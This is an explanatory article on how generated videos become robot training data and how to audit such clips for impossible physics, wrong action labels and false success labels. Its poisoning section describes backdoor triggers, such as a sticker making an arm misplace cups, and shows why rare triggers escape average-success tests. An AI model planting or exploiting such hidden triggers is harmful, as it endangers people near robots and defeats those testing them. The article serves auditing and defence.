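# Auditing generated robot demonstrations for physical errors, wrong labels and hidden triggers

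## How generated video becomes robot training data

Many robots now learn to handle objects by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and motor commands. A neural network, called the policy, then learns to produce similar commands from similar images. These recordings take a lot of work to make because someone has to steer the robot through each new task, often dozens of times. Generative video models can replace some of this work. A video model produces a clip of the robot doing the task, a second model infers motor commands that would account for the motion, and the policy trains on the pair as it would on a real recording. A generated demonstration consists of the clip, its instruction, the inferred commands (its action labels) and any record of the outcome. Developers of self-driving systems also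 use generated footage for scenes that are hard to capture, such as night-time incidents.

Models estimate the frames, the actions and often the outcome label in a generated training example, so almost nothing in it is measured. A clip can look good even when one of these estimates is wrong.

### One clip, from photograph to policy

Suppose a laboratory wants its robot arm to put a cup on a shelf. It has a few thousand recordings of the arm moving objects on a table, but none with a shelf. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step method for roughly this situation.

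They start with a video model already trained on internet footage (WAN2.1 in most of their robot experiments) and train it further on the robot's own recordings, so that it learns how this arm bends and how its gripper closes. To keep the model from losing what it learned from the internet, they train only a small set of added weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation.

Next, someone prompts the model with a photograph of the arm in front of the shelf, with the cup on the table, and the instruction "put the cup on the shelf". The model uses the photograph as the first frame and generates the rest of the video. To make another clip, they can move the cup and take another photograph, without ever moving the real arm.

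The generated clip contains no robot commands, so the third step adds them. An inverse dynamics model takes two frames and predicts the sequence of actions that led from one to the other. Jang and colleagues slide it along the clip one frame at a time to label every moment. They deliberately withhold the instruction and the robot's joint readings so that the model learns only how the robot moves. It trains on real recordings, where the actions are known, and by default these are the same recordings used to adapt the video model. In the cup example, the model that generates the reach to the shelf and the model that labels it are therefore both extrapolating from the same tabletop movements, so there is no particular reason to expect the labeller to correct the generator's mistakes.

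A latent action model can label the clips instead. It compares a frame with the frame one second later and compresses the visible change into a short numerical code. Training it requires no motor commands from the target robot, so it can learn from videos of people as well as robots. However, its codes are not motor commands, and Jang and colleagues use the inverse dynamics labels whenever a policy has to learn from generated clips alone.

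In the last step, the policy learns to map the image and the instruction to the inferred actions. Real recordings also contain the robot's joint positions, but generated clips don't, so the team fills that slot with zeros. This did no harm in their preliminary experiments.

In their most striking test, they adapted the video model on 2,884 recordings of a humanoid robot picking up and putting down objects in one environment, then prompted it for other actions. By their count, the robot learned 22 new behaviours, including pouring and opening hinged objects. They tested 14 tasks in familiar surroundings, training the policy on only 50 generated clips per task. Average success was 43.2%, against 11.2% for a baseline, the same policy trained on the real pick-and-place recordings. Success varied widely between tasks, with 95% for watering flowers, 90% for hitting a keyboard and 10% for closing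 a lunchbox. Some tasks gave partial credit (picking up the bottle counted as half of pouring), which explains part of the baseline's score. On 13 tasks in environments new to the robot, the policy scored 28.5% and the baseline scored zero.

The team's other main result is that adding more generated clips raised success rates in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. The team started with 720, 2,400 or 7,200 human demonstrations and added up to 240,000 generated clips, 333 times the smallest human set. Each doubling of the number of clips raised the success rate by about the same amount. Training on generated clips alone gave a 20.6% success rate across 24 tasks. Generating the 240,000 clips took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors.

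Gains on physical robots were smaller but consistent. Most tasks had 10 to 13 real recordings, and adding generated clips raised average success from 37% to 46.4% on four humanoid tasks, from 23% to 37% on three tasks with a Franka arm, and from 21% to 45.5% on two tasks with the cheap SO-100 arm. These gains are good reasons to use generated data, but they are weak evidence that the individual clips were sound, since a policy can improve even when many of its training examples are faulty.

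### Generators that take text and generators that take actions

DreamGen's video model takes an instruction and has to invent the motion. Another family of models takes the motor commands and predicts what the cameras would show. Both go by the name "world model", which causes some confusion. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey, separate the models in this field by what goes in and what comes out:

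- text-conditioned world model ("passive" in their terms): p(future frames | current frame, instruction)
- action-conditioned world model ("controllable"): p(future frames | current frame, actions)
- inverse dynamics model: p(actions | frames)
- policy: p(actions | current frame, instruction)

They treat all four as queries of one idealised joint distribution over future frames and actions. Summing out the actions leaves a text-conditioned video generator, and summing out the frames leaves a policy.

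A text-conditioned world model generates whole demonstrations, as with the cup. An action-conditioned one replaces the simulator. In the closed loop that *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes, the policy chooses actions from the current frame, the model generates the frames that follow, and the policy chooses again from those. Researchers use this loop to compare policies without running each one on a robot. They can also collect training data in it, and *DeltaWorld* (2026) cites earlier work that gathered demonstrations entirely inside a learned model.

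Where to look for errors depends on whether the generator takes text or actions as input. When it takes text, the video comes first and the actions are estimated from it, so a label may not match the motion. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) warns of this misalignment. When the generator takes actions, the commands are known, but the frames may show the wrong result, such as a cup ending up somewhere the arm's move would not have put it. Data without such errors has dynamics preservation, meaning that actions have the same effects in the generated data as on the real system. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares generated motion with the commanded motion. It finds that models trained on expert demonstrations do better on the demonstrated actions and struggle with others, where the arm drifts from its commands or the image breaks up. This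 matters because a policy that is still learning makes many moves that no expert would.

### What laboratories use in late 2026

These models have become less distinct since DreamGen. NVIDIA's technical report *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a single network that does all four jobs. Its developers train it by adding noise to different parts of a sequence. If they add noise only to the frames, the network learns to predict video; if only to the actions, it learns to infer them; if to both, it learns to generate the two together. The released versions have 16 and 64 billion parameters and open weights. A laboratory could now use the same weights to generate the cup clip and label it, which is convenient, but a fault in those weights could then affect both the video and its labels.

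On 5 November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced additional Cosmos 3 models for interactive simulation. O’Shei (2026) reports in *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* that one predicts frames directly from a two-armed robot's control values, while another uses a conventional physics simulator for contact and depth and generates only the realistic picture. In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford built a world-action model, which needs no separate labeller because it generates both video and actions, in either order or jointly.

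Researchers still use the DreamGen pattern of generator, labeller and policy, usually with a filter added. *VeriTouch* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 model to produce two camera views and touch-sensor readings from the gripper. A verifier then discards bad clips before the inverse dynamics model labels the rest. Averaged over four policies and five real tasks, the success rate was 19.4% with real recordings alone, 22.9% with unfiltered generated clips added, and 33.8% with verified clips added instead. The filtered and unfiltered tests used the same generator, labeller and ratio of generated to real data, so about three quarters of the total gain came from filtering the clips.

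Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use no teleoperation in *Grounded-Dreamer*. They rebuild the scene in a physics simulator from a few photographs, and software collects 100 to 150 runs of each task there. They use those runs to adapt the labeller and an older NVIDIA generator, Cosmos-Predict 2.5. Before training a policy, they replay the inferred actions in the simulator and keep the clips whose actions complete the task. One widely used policy, π0.5, succeeded in 55% of trials across seven real tasks when trained only on these clips, compared with 64% when trained on 50 human demonstrations per task.

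NVIDIA (2026) presented an industrial version, Cosmos Data Factory, on 18 November. It lets a coding agent curate, generate and label a dataset from two typed prompts. Its uses include driving scenarios and rare events, such as a person falling in a warehouse. NVIDIA advertises "prompt-to-data without human steering", and at that scale it is quite possible that nobody watches most of the clips.

### The parts of a demonstration

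To say what can be wrong with a demonstration, it helps to write it down as a tuple. Wang and colleagues use an instruction plus a sequence of observation-action pairs. With an outcome or safety label added, this becomes

D = (V, ℓ, A, y)

where V is the frames, ℓ the instruction, A the action labels and y the outcome or safety label.

| Part | In the cup example | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
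| V, frames | The arm lifts the cup and sets it on the shelf | A photograph for the first frame, the generator for the rest |
| ℓ, instruction | "Put the cup on the shelf" | A person or a language model; it is also the generator's prompt |
| A, actions | Joint and gripper commands at each moment | An inverse dynamics or latent action model; with an action-conditioned generator, whoever or whatever supplied the commands |
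| y, label | Cup on shelf, no collision | A vision-language judge (a model that scores clips), a simulator replay, or nobody |

Researchers who build labellers are fairly open that A is an estimate. *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026) treats its recovered actions as "pseudo-labels rather than ground-truth robot commands" and filters them along with the videos. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), which turns footage of people into footage of a robot hand, keeps the inverse dynamics model's estimates of the finger joints but corrects its wrist positions using a separate reconstruction of the human hand, which locates the wrist more accurately. Wang and colleagues found that their labeller's output was closer to the robot's current position than to the command it should be following, so they shift the labels in time to compensate.

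The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook. In an imitation pipeline, leaving the label y blank amounts to marking the clip a success, because the policy learns to copy whatever is in the training set. The instruction can't replace the label, because it records only what somebody asked the generator for. It doesn't show whether the cup in the clip reached the shelf, or whether the arm knocked a glass on the way. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a robot placing a mug, in which the mug's outline at the target position is a goal and not an observed outcome.

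### Poisoning, backdoors and the audit

The errors described so far are accidental. Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of data or a model so that whatever trains on it behaves incorrectly. One possible result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue, called the trigger, is present. The trigger can be an object, a word or a visual pattern. For example, an attacker might make the arm release cups too early when there is a yellow sticker on the edge of the shelf. The arm would still place cups correctly in any test without the sticker.

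*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, a July 2026 survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues, divides the life of a backdoor into five phases. In implantation, the attacker uses demonstrations, captions or maps to plant an association between a trigger and a corrupted prediction or action. During dormancy, the association survives training and ordinary tests fail to detect it. Activation occurs when the robot encounters the trigger, and expression is the corrupted prediction or action that follows. Reinforcement occurs if the system stores the bad outcome as legitimate experience and trains on it.

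Liu and colleagues point out that one poisoned generator can produce many poisoned demonstrations, which can contaminate policies that were never exposed to the original attack. The laboratory with the cup could have collected all its own recordings honestly and still received poisoned demonstrations from a video model it downloaded.

They propose auditing the generated samples for physical consistency, constraint satisfaction and trigger-conditioned artifacts. Physical consistency means that the motion agrees with geometry, mechanics and the limits of the robot. For example, the cup should not pass through the shelf, and the elbow should not bend backwards. Constraint satisfaction means that the clip respects the safety rules and the terms of the task, such as keeping the arm clear of a person's hand. Trigger-conditioned artifacts are errors that occur only, or far more often, when a particular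 cue is in the scene. A single clip can hardly show that an error depends on a cue, because that requires comparing clips with the cue to clips without it.

Liu and colleagues add that "video quality is insufficient" as a test, and that the audit must establish whether the generated clips preserve dynamics and safety labels. In terms of the tuple, A must have the effects that V shows, and y must be true of what happens in V. They give no procedure for meeting this requirement. They also note in the survey that existing benchmarks lack tests for contamination by synthetic data, and that so far only isolated papers, each with its own setup, have shown such contamination.

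## How a convincing video can teach the wrong behaviour

In imitation learning, a training program compares the policy's action with the action label and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. With squared error, the program minimises

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖π_θ(Vᵢ, ℓᵢ) − Aᵢ‖²

The sum runs over the N labelled moments in the training set. Vᵢ is the frame at moment i, ℓᵢ the instruction, Aᵢ the action label, and π_θ(Vᵢ, ℓᵢ) the action that a policy with weights θ would take.

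The frame is only an input to this formula, so sharpening it doesn't change the target Aᵢ. If the label sends the gripper 10 cm to the left of the cup, training pulls the policy toward that spot, however good the frame looks. The formula also leaves out the outcome label y, so a failed clip that gets into the training set by mistake counts as much as any other.

Picture quality is probably still some guide to a clip's value, because it can affect training indirectly. The policy must handle real camera images after training on generated ones, and the inverse dynamics model infers the actions from the frames, so it will probably label them poorly if the gripper is smeared. But a clip that looks fine can be wrong in at least three ways.

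### Impossible events, wrong actions and false verdicts

**The video shows something that could not happen.** *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) tests video models by extracting the actions from their clips and running them in a simulator. In one clip from Wan 2.6, the strongest model overall in these tests, the fingers touch an object without gripping it, yet it rises. The same motion fails in the simulator. *Dream.exe* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test and found levitating objects, "phantom grasps" and arms that move in ways their joints don't allow. The last two accounted for most of the failed trials.

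Suppose the gripper in the cup clip stops a centimetre short of the cup, but the cup rises with it anyway. Even if the labeller recovers the gripper's path perfectly, the policy will learn to stop a centimetre short, because that works in the video. To avoid this, *V-Dreamer* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes only the object's path from the generated video and uses separate software to choose the grasp and work out how the arm should move.

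**A correct video can be given the wrong action labels.** *RoboWM-Bench* also tested its labellers on videos of real robots succeeding at real tasks, so the physics in the videos was correct. One labeller, an inverse dynamics model trained on 50 real recordings per task, inferred actions that succeeded in simulation 71.4% of the time on average, and only half the time for putting an object in a drawer. Pretraining it on simulated data raised the average to 95.7%. The simulator probably didn't cause the failures, because when the robot's original commands were replayed in it, all 140 runs ended as they had in the real world. Most of the remaining errors involved shallow grasps, where a small mistake is enough to drop the object.

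Generated clips are probably harder to label than real ones. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) points out that inverse dynamics models generalise poorly beyond their training data, and new behaviours are the main reason to generate clips. *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining* (2026) gives a rough idea of where failures arise in a robot that predicts a video and then infers its actions from it. Bad predicted video accounted for 62% of failures. In the other 38%, the inferred action was wrong, though the predicted video could be accurate, and the robot misplaced objects, missed grasps or hit things. *RoboCurate* (2026) therefore checks the actions as well as the plausibility of the hand's path.

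In some clips, a physical error in the video also makes the label wrong. *RoboWM-Bench* describes arms that change shape slightly as they move. The hand reaches its target in the video, but the joint angles inferred from the video put the real hand somewhere else.

**A realistic video with correct actions can still be wrongly labelled a success.** Suppose the arm sets a cup on the shelf and knocks over a glass on the way. The motion is physically possible, and the commands would produce it. A judge that checks only the cup marks the clip as a success, so the clip teaches the policy to knock over the glass. Liu and colleagues describe how poisoned data can make a hazardous lane change look low-cost, or make a robot's close approach to a person look safe. They also cite an attack on driving data that biased a model's predictions while the trajectories still looked realistic.

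Some evidence suggests that judgements of generated video are biased towards success. For their benchmark *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran policies inside two action-conditioned world models and had a vision-language model judge whether each run had succeeded. Success rates in both world models were consistently higher than in a physics simulator. The researchers suspect that the world models had partly overfitted to successful runs. The comparison can't show whether the world models generated successes where there should have been failures or the judge missed visible failures, but either error would make the recorded success rate too high.

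### The arithmetic of a rare error

Now suppose the errors occur only when a yellow sticker is in view. The sticker appears in 1% of the training clips, and in all of those the label puts the cup 10 cm too far to the left.

For a given image x, the expected squared error of an output f splits into two parts:

E[(a − f)² | x] = Var(a | x) + (f − E[a | x])²

The variance of the labels doesn't depend on the policy. The policy can only bring the other part to zero, by outputting the conditional mean E[a | x], which is the average label for images like x. Its optimal output beside the sticker is therefore the average label there, and the other 99% of the data doesn't affect it.

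Suppose a share p of the clips contain the sticker, and a share q of those clips carry a bias of size b. The average label over the whole dataset then shifts by p × q × b, while the policy's behaviour near the sticker shifts by q × b.

| Sticker clips that carry the 10 cm bias | Shift in the average label | Shift in behaviour near the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 cm | 10 cm |
| Half | 0.05 cm | 5 cm |

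The local shift doesn't depend on p, so making the sticker rarer doesn't reduce the error when it is present. If the sticker were ten times rarer, the average would move by 0.01 cm, but the robot would still miss by 10 cm when the sticker was present.

A high average success rate can also hide complete failure in one situation. Suppose the sticker appears in 1% of trials. A robot that succeeds in 90% of trials without the sticker and in none with it will score 89.1% overall, and a test of 100 trials has a 37% chance of never including the sticker. Testing on held-out generated clips is even worse, because those clips carry the same bias, so a policy that repeats the mistake matches their labels.

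The calculation assumes that the network can recognise the sticker and that enough training clips contain it for the network to learn from it. A network that ignored the sticker would be off by 0.1 cm everywhere, which would do no harm. The number of clips with the sticker depends on the size of the dataset. Jang and colleagues used 50 clips per task to teach new behaviours, and 1% of that is half a clip, while 1% of their set of 240,000 is 2,400 clips, which is plenty to learn from.

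The error also depends on how the policy represents actions. Many current policies, including the three that Jang and colleagues trained, use diffusion or a related method that learns the distribution of the labels. If half of the sticker clips were clean, such a policy would tend to place the cup correctly about half the time and miss by 10 cm the rest. A policy trained with squared error would instead learn the mean of the labels and miss by 5 cm every time. On a deep shelf, the consistent 5 cm error might well be safer.

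Mixing in real recordings reduces the bias only partly, or not at all. Jang and colleagues mix real and generated data in equal parts, which would halve the bias if the sticker were equally common in both. But if nobody recorded the real robot next to a yellow sticker, every label for that situation comes from the generator and the error stays at 10 cm. This matters because laboratories generate clips to cover situations they haven't recorded.

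### How one generator spreads a fault

Random errors are much less of a worry. If a labeller misses by about 5 cm, in a different direction each time, the average of 100 labels for the same situation will typically be off by about half a centimetre, because the average of independent errors shrinks with the square root of their number. This is probably one reason why noisy generated data is useful. A bias in the generator doesn't cancel, because it points in the same direction in every clip, so training on more clips teaches the robot the bias more reliably.

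A few altered demonstrations could lead to thousands of faulty clips. For the simulated kitchen, Jang and colleagues trained the video model on 1,200 human demonstrations and then generated up to 240,000 clips, or 200 for every demonstration. If an attacker had altered 12 of the demonstrations so that the arm let go too early near a yellow sticker, and the video model had learned the association, the number of faulty clips would depend on how often the sticker appeared in the starting images. The laboratory could generate 2,400 faulty clips if the sticker appeared in 1% of those images, and 24,000 if it appeared in 10%. Whether 12 altered demonstrations would be enough to teach the model the association depends on the attack.

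The policy's training set would not include the 12 altered recordings. It would contain new videos, with different cups in different places, so a search for the original files or near-copies would find nothing. Liu and colleagues base their warning on earlier attacks in which poisoned training examples made a generative model fail on chosen prompts. Extending this to robots is their inference, but it requires only that the policy learn from its labels.

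The same thing can happen without an attacker. If a popular video model has learned to show objects rising when fingers touch them, everyone who downloads it may generate videos with phantom grasps, and several laboratories could independently train robots with the same weakness.

### Do better-looking videos train better robots?

Jang and colleagues used DreamGen Bench, their benchmark for video models, to test directly whether the models with the best video scores also produce the best policies. Automated judges scored eight models on whether the robot carried out the instruction and whether the motion obeyed physics. The team then trained policies on about 7,000 clips from each model and tested them in the simulated kitchen. Models with higher scores produced better policies, and the team calls the correlation strong.

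This correlation is evidence in favour of scoring videos, but the choice of models weakens it. The eight models were four video generators, each tested with and without further training on the robot's own recordings. In the kitchen scenes, by one judge's count, the untuned versions followed the instruction in at most 4.2% of clips and the tuned versions in 68.8% to 79.2%. Because the two groups are so far apart, much of the correlation may reflect the benefit of tuning. It is weaker evidence that the score can pick the best of several tuned generators, which is the choice a laboratory usually faces. The score also measures more than looks, since a beautiful clip of the wrong task scores badly.

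*WorldArena* comes closer to testing visual quality in general. Shang and colleagues averaged 16 measures of video quality, from sharpness to the accuracy of the arm's path, into one score. It correlated at 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, 0.600 with the success of policies trained on the clips, and 0.360 with success when the model's predictions drove the robot directly. A correlation of 0.600 would mean that the score accounts for about a third of the variation in policy success, but the team trained policies on clips from only six generators, so the true relationship could be anything from none to very close.

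In *Dream.exe*, Zhao and colleagues gave eight video models 101 kitchen tasks, extracted the robot's path from each clip and ran it in a simulator. Physical plausibility, as scored by two vision-language judges, had almost no correlation with success at the task (−0.03). LTX 2.3 ranked first for plausibility but last for success, at 3.9%. The highest success rate of any model was 16.5%.

The −0.03 correlation depends heavily on LTX 2.3. Without that model, the paper's figures give a correlation of about 0.5 across the remaining versions. Human viewers also ranked LTX 2.3 last for physical plausibility, and across all 11 model versions their plausibility ratings correlate with success at about 0.6. These results seem to show that the automated judges were badly wrong about one model and that people were a moderately good guide. That is a narrower conclusion than the one Zhao and colleagues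 draw, since they read the human ratings as confirming a mismatch between looks and success. The automated judges' error is still a problem for anyone who relies on such a judge to sort hundreds of thousands of clips.

Errors in the extraction step make the comparison even harder to interpret. When Zhao and colleagues put recordings of successful runs through the same process, only 60.4% succeeded on replay, and supplying the true depth of the scene raised this to 98.1%. Some of the generated clips must have failed for the same reason. *RoboProbe* (2026) raises this as a general objection to tests that execute actions extracted from video, since the extraction software may fail on unfamiliar motion or a distorted robot. But a training pipeline also has to extract actions, so a clip that the software can't process correctly may be a poor training example whatever the cause.

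*RoboWM-Bench* reports that an established benchmark of visual plausibility barely distinguished the models tested, because clips from all of them scored nearly perfectly. But in the simulator, Wan 2.6 succeeded in only 20% of trials at picking up an object with the robot arm and in none at putting one in a drawer. A version of NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict 2.5 tuned on 50 recordings per task succeeded in 50% and 20% of trials, respectively.

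Results also differ by use and by measure. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) studied world models for evaluating policies and found that image and aesthetic quality correlated strongly with usefulness, while background consistency correlated negatively, at −0.45. A model that ignores the robot's actions can score well on background consistency, presumably because a scene where little happens is easy to keep consistent. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested world models as planning aids and concluded that responding correctly to commands matters more than looking good. In robotic manipulation, the best model raised success only from 44.5% to 46.5%.

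In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. Researchers in that field have long known that a model can get better at predicting without getting better at supporting decisions, a problem they call objective mismatch. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, argue that work on video world models has run into the same problem. They accept that visual quality can track usefulness in some settings, but they think the main question for synthetic data is whether it improves the policy trained on it. Many benchmarks don't test this. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, found that none in its world-model category executes what the model predicts.

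By that standard, generated data often does well even when unfiltered, as it did on average for Jang and colleagues and for Wang and colleagues. In *WorldArena*, the untrained policy succeeded 2% of the time at adjusting a bottle and 5% at clicking a bell. After training on 25 clips per task from the best generator, it reached 45% and 71%. Training on real data gave 77% and 66%, so the generated clips did better on the bell task. The worst result was 1% on the bottle task, slightly below the untrained policy.

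A robot could show these gains and still fail every time it works beside the yellow sticker. If the sticker appears in 1% of trials, failing all of them lowers average success by at most one percentage point. The humanoid in Jang and colleagues' tests gained more than nine points from generated data, so a one-point loss could go unnoticed.

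## Testing a video against physical constraints

A cup passing through a shelf breaks a rule that a tester can write down and a program can check. Testers can recover the objects' positions from the clip and compare their motion with the rule, or they can ask a vision-language model whether the motion looks possible. Measuring the motion takes more work but seems considerably more accurate. *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored the same physical properties both ways. The measured scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, compared with 0.14 for the vision-language model's scores. Neither method can find an error that breaks no physical rule, such as an arm putting a cup in the wrong place.

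### Recovering the scene from the pixels

A clip contains only pixels, so the tester first has to estimate where everything was. Wu, Pi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency*, start by naming the object to test. One model finds it in the image, and another, SAM 2, traces its outline through the clip. A program called MegaSaM then estimates the camera's path, its focal length and the depth of each pixel, which together place every pixel in 3D space. This separates the object's movement from the camera's. A point tracker, CoTracker3, follows marks on the object's surface from frame to frame, and the team looks up each mark in MegaSaM's reconstruction to get its path through space.

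The robot's shape is easier to check than the cup's, because the laboratory knows the length of every link in the arm. *RoboWorM* (Le Thien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to locate points on the robot in 3D, using real recordings that include the joint angles needed to calculate the true positions. A generated clip has no recorded angles, so the network estimates the positions from the frames alone. The team runs it five times from different random starting points and averages the results. A tester could work out most of the joint angles from these positions.

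The network's output becomes unstable on frames unlike those it trained on, and the team uses this instability to flag clips, because scattered positions don't fit the known link lengths. But a physically correct clip can also differ from the frames the network trained on. If a laboratory generates clips in new kitchens to widen its own training data, the network might flag some of them because of the kitchen, even though the arm moves correctly.

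Testers can also check whether the fixed parts of the scene stay fixed. *StrideWorld* (2026) recovers the camera's position, predicts where held-out points in the scene should appear, and measures the angle between the predicted and tracked directions. A generator that hardly moves the camera gets a good average on this test, so the benchmark also compares frames with similar amounts of image motion. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2025) similarly use the error of an ordinary 3D reconstruction in *Synthetic Video Enhances Physical Fidelity in Video Synthesis*. They call such measures imperfect and combine them with human ratings.

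### Rules as residuals

A residual is a number that shows how far the recovered motion departs from a rule. If the motion obeys the rule exactly, the residual is zero. These are simple versions for the cup example:

| Rule | Residual |
|---|---|
| A rigid object keeps its shape | abs(dᵢⱼ(t) / dᵢⱼ(0) − 1) |
| An object doesn't vanish | Share of frames in which the object is missing although it should be in view with nothing in front of it |
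| Solid objects don't overlap | Largest value of max(0, −s_B(x)) over the points x of object A |
| Joints stay within their range | max(0, q − q_max, q_min − q) |
| Joints stay below their top speed | max(0, abs(q(t + Δt) − q(t)) / Δt − v_max) |
| An object is either supported or falling | min(gap / τ_gap, abs(a − g) / τ_a) |

dᵢⱼ is the distance between two points on the same object, and s_B(x) is the distance from point x to the surface of object B, negative inside B. q is a joint's angle, and Δt is the time between frames. In the last row, gap is the distance from the object to the nearest thing that could hold it up, a is the object's downward acceleration, g is gravity, and the two τ values are tolerances.

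The last rule uses the smaller of two terms, the object's distance from the nearest support and the difference between its acceleration and g. It needs both because an object can be either supported or falling. The first term is zero for a cup on the shelf, and the second is zero for a falling cup. If a cup rises while the gripper is still a centimetre away, both terms are large. For standing objects, Chen and colleagues also check balance by fitting a plane to the supporting surface and testing whether the object's centre of mass lies above its area of contact.

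The video alone is not enough to check the overlap rule, because the camera records only the near side of each object. A laboratory usually has a 3D model of its robot and can scan the shelf, but it may have to guess the shape of the cup.

Even the rule that rigid objects keep their shape is hard to apply. Wu and colleagues track many pairs of points and measure how much their distance ratios differ from one another, so that a gradual drift in the scale of the reconstruction doesn't count as deformation. But a cup that swelled evenly by 20% would also pass, because every ratio would rise to 1.2. To catch this, they check whether the product of an object's image height h and its depth Z stays constant, as it should because image height is inversely proportional to depth. In the swelling cup, ln(hZ) would rise by ln 1.2, or about 0.18. However, a cup that tips over to pour also changes its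 height in the image, so this check can raise false alarms in ordinary robot tasks.

Le Thien and colleagues check the robot by comparing the distance between connected points with the known length of the link between them. They also measure jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because it spikes when a hand jumps between frames.

### Setting the tolerance from real clips

Real clips don't produce residuals of zero either, because of tracking errors. Suppose the robot's hand is still in a video at 24 frames per second, and the tracked position is off by 1 mm in alternating directions from frame to frame. Le Thien and colleagues calculate jerk from four successive positions with weights 1, −3, 3 and −1, so the errors add up to 8 mm. Dividing by the cube of the frame interval gives a jerk of about 110 m/s³ for a hand that isn't moving. A tester who took the tolerance from the robot's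 manual would therefore reject almost every clip.

Le Thien and colleagues calibrate their scores by running real clips through the same trackers. They take the 95th percentile of each residual on these clips and divide every new score by it, so a score of 1 means that about 95% of the real clips had a smaller residual. They choose the cut-off for each type of robot by comparing the scores with human labels, rather than rejecting everything above 1. This seems sensible, especially since the reference clips come from the network's own training data, where its errors are probably smaller than on new recordings.

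Chen and colleagues set their tolerances by hand and then compare the scores with human ratings. They allow for the reconstruction program's error, which they put at 0.08 to 0.15 on their deformation measure. But some of their tolerances are too loose for robot data. For example, an object gets the full velocity score if its velocity error is below 0.5 m/s, and a careful robot arm may never move that fast.

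Using several rules increases the number of false alarms. If a tester sets all six tolerances in the table at the 95th percentile and the errors are independent, 26% of real clips will break at least one rule. To bring this down to 5%, the tester has to set each tolerance at about the 99th percentile. A laboratory with 50 real recordings can't estimate that percentile reliably, because on average only half a recording would lie above it.

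False alarms often do little harm. If a laboratory generates 240,000 clips and wrongly rejects 5%, it loses 12,000 clips that it can generate again. The harm is greater if the wrongly rejected clips mostly show one kind of motion, such as quick reaches or grasps that the arm partly hides, because the policy will then be trained on few examples of it. It is therefore better to reject only the clips far outside the tolerance, flag those near it, and have someone watch a sample of both.

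Some clips can't be measured, and a tester shouldn't count them as passes. *PhysQ2QBench* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports what share of its comparisons were measurable. It also calculates the overall score twice, once with every missing value set to perfect and once with every missing value set to zero. This gives a range, which is wide if the trackers often failed.

A tolerance also lets through small errors that point the same way in every clip. If the gripper always stops 1 cm short and the tolerance is 2 cm, every clip passes and the policy learns to stop short. The tester can find this by recording each error with its direction and averaging the errors over a thousand clips, because random tracking errors mostly cancel. Trackers also have biases, so the average should match the average for real clips rather than equal zero.

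### A falling cup

An object released from rest falls a distance

s = ½gt²

With g = 9.81 m/s², an object dropped from rest falls 0.31 m in the first 0.25 s and 1.23 m in the first 0.5 s. Doubling the time quadruples the distance, which would only double if the object fell at constant speed.

At 24 frames per second, the tester compares the drop after 6 frames with the drop after 12. The tester can measure both distances in pixels, because converting them to metres would multiply both by the same number and leave their ratio unchanged. Cui and colleagues apply the same law to a block sliding down a ramp, where the acceleration is smaller but still constant. In one generated clip, the measured ratio was 31.2% below the correct value.

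The scale cancels only if the object stays at the same distance from the camera. Cui and colleagues describe an object that is 9% farther away at the second measurement, so it looks 8% smaller and the ratio comes out at 3.67 instead of 4. They correct for this by multiplying by the ratio of estimated depths. On motion-capture recordings of balls, their depth ratios were off by 4.6% on average, compared with 12.5% when they assumed constant depth. The method works for a ball moving in a straight line in front of a fixed camera, and other situations need different geometric calculations.

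The moment of release matters even more. If the tester marks it one frame too early, the ratio for a perfect fall is 11²/5², or 4.84. If the tester marks it one frame too late, the ratio is 13²/7², or 3.45. The error is larger in robot clips because the falls are short. A cup that drops 30 cm from a shelf reaches the table in about six frames, and if the tester compares frames 3 and 6, the same mistakes give 6.25 and 3.06. A tester who fits a curve of constant acceleration to the whole track doesn't need to know the exact release frame, although six points still don't constrain the curve very well.

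The ratio can't reveal a wrong value of gravity. On the Moon, the cup would fall 0.05 m and then 0.20 m, and the ratio would again be 4. A clip played at half speed also passes, though its apparent gravity is a quarter of the real value. This happens in practice: *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) found that generated objects tend to fall too slowly. The paper measures effective gravity as 2h/t², where h is the height of the drop and t is the fall time. To rule out errors of scale, it also compares two balls dropped from different heights in one clip. The squares of their fall times should have the same ratio as the heights, whatever the gravity, scale, focal length or frame rate.

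A tester needs a known length and a known frame rate to check gravity in a video. The robot arm usually provides the length, because the laboratory knows how long its links are. *Foresight at the Event Boundary* (2026) compares the time from release to impact with √(2h/g), the expected time to fall from height h, and allows an error of one frame. For a drop of half a metre at 24 frames per second, that tolerance accepts any gravity between about 7.7 and 13.0 m/s². The test would detect a cup falling under lunar gravity, but not one that took 10% too long to fall.

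### Asking a vision-language model

Most benchmarks for the physics of generated video rely at least partly on judgements. Chen and colleagues note that VideoPhy-2 and PhyWorldBench use people and automated judges, while WorldModelBench uses a yes-or-no judgement for each of five physical laws. A vision-language judge needs no camera estimate or 3D model, and it can judge a towel or a splash of water as easily as a cup.

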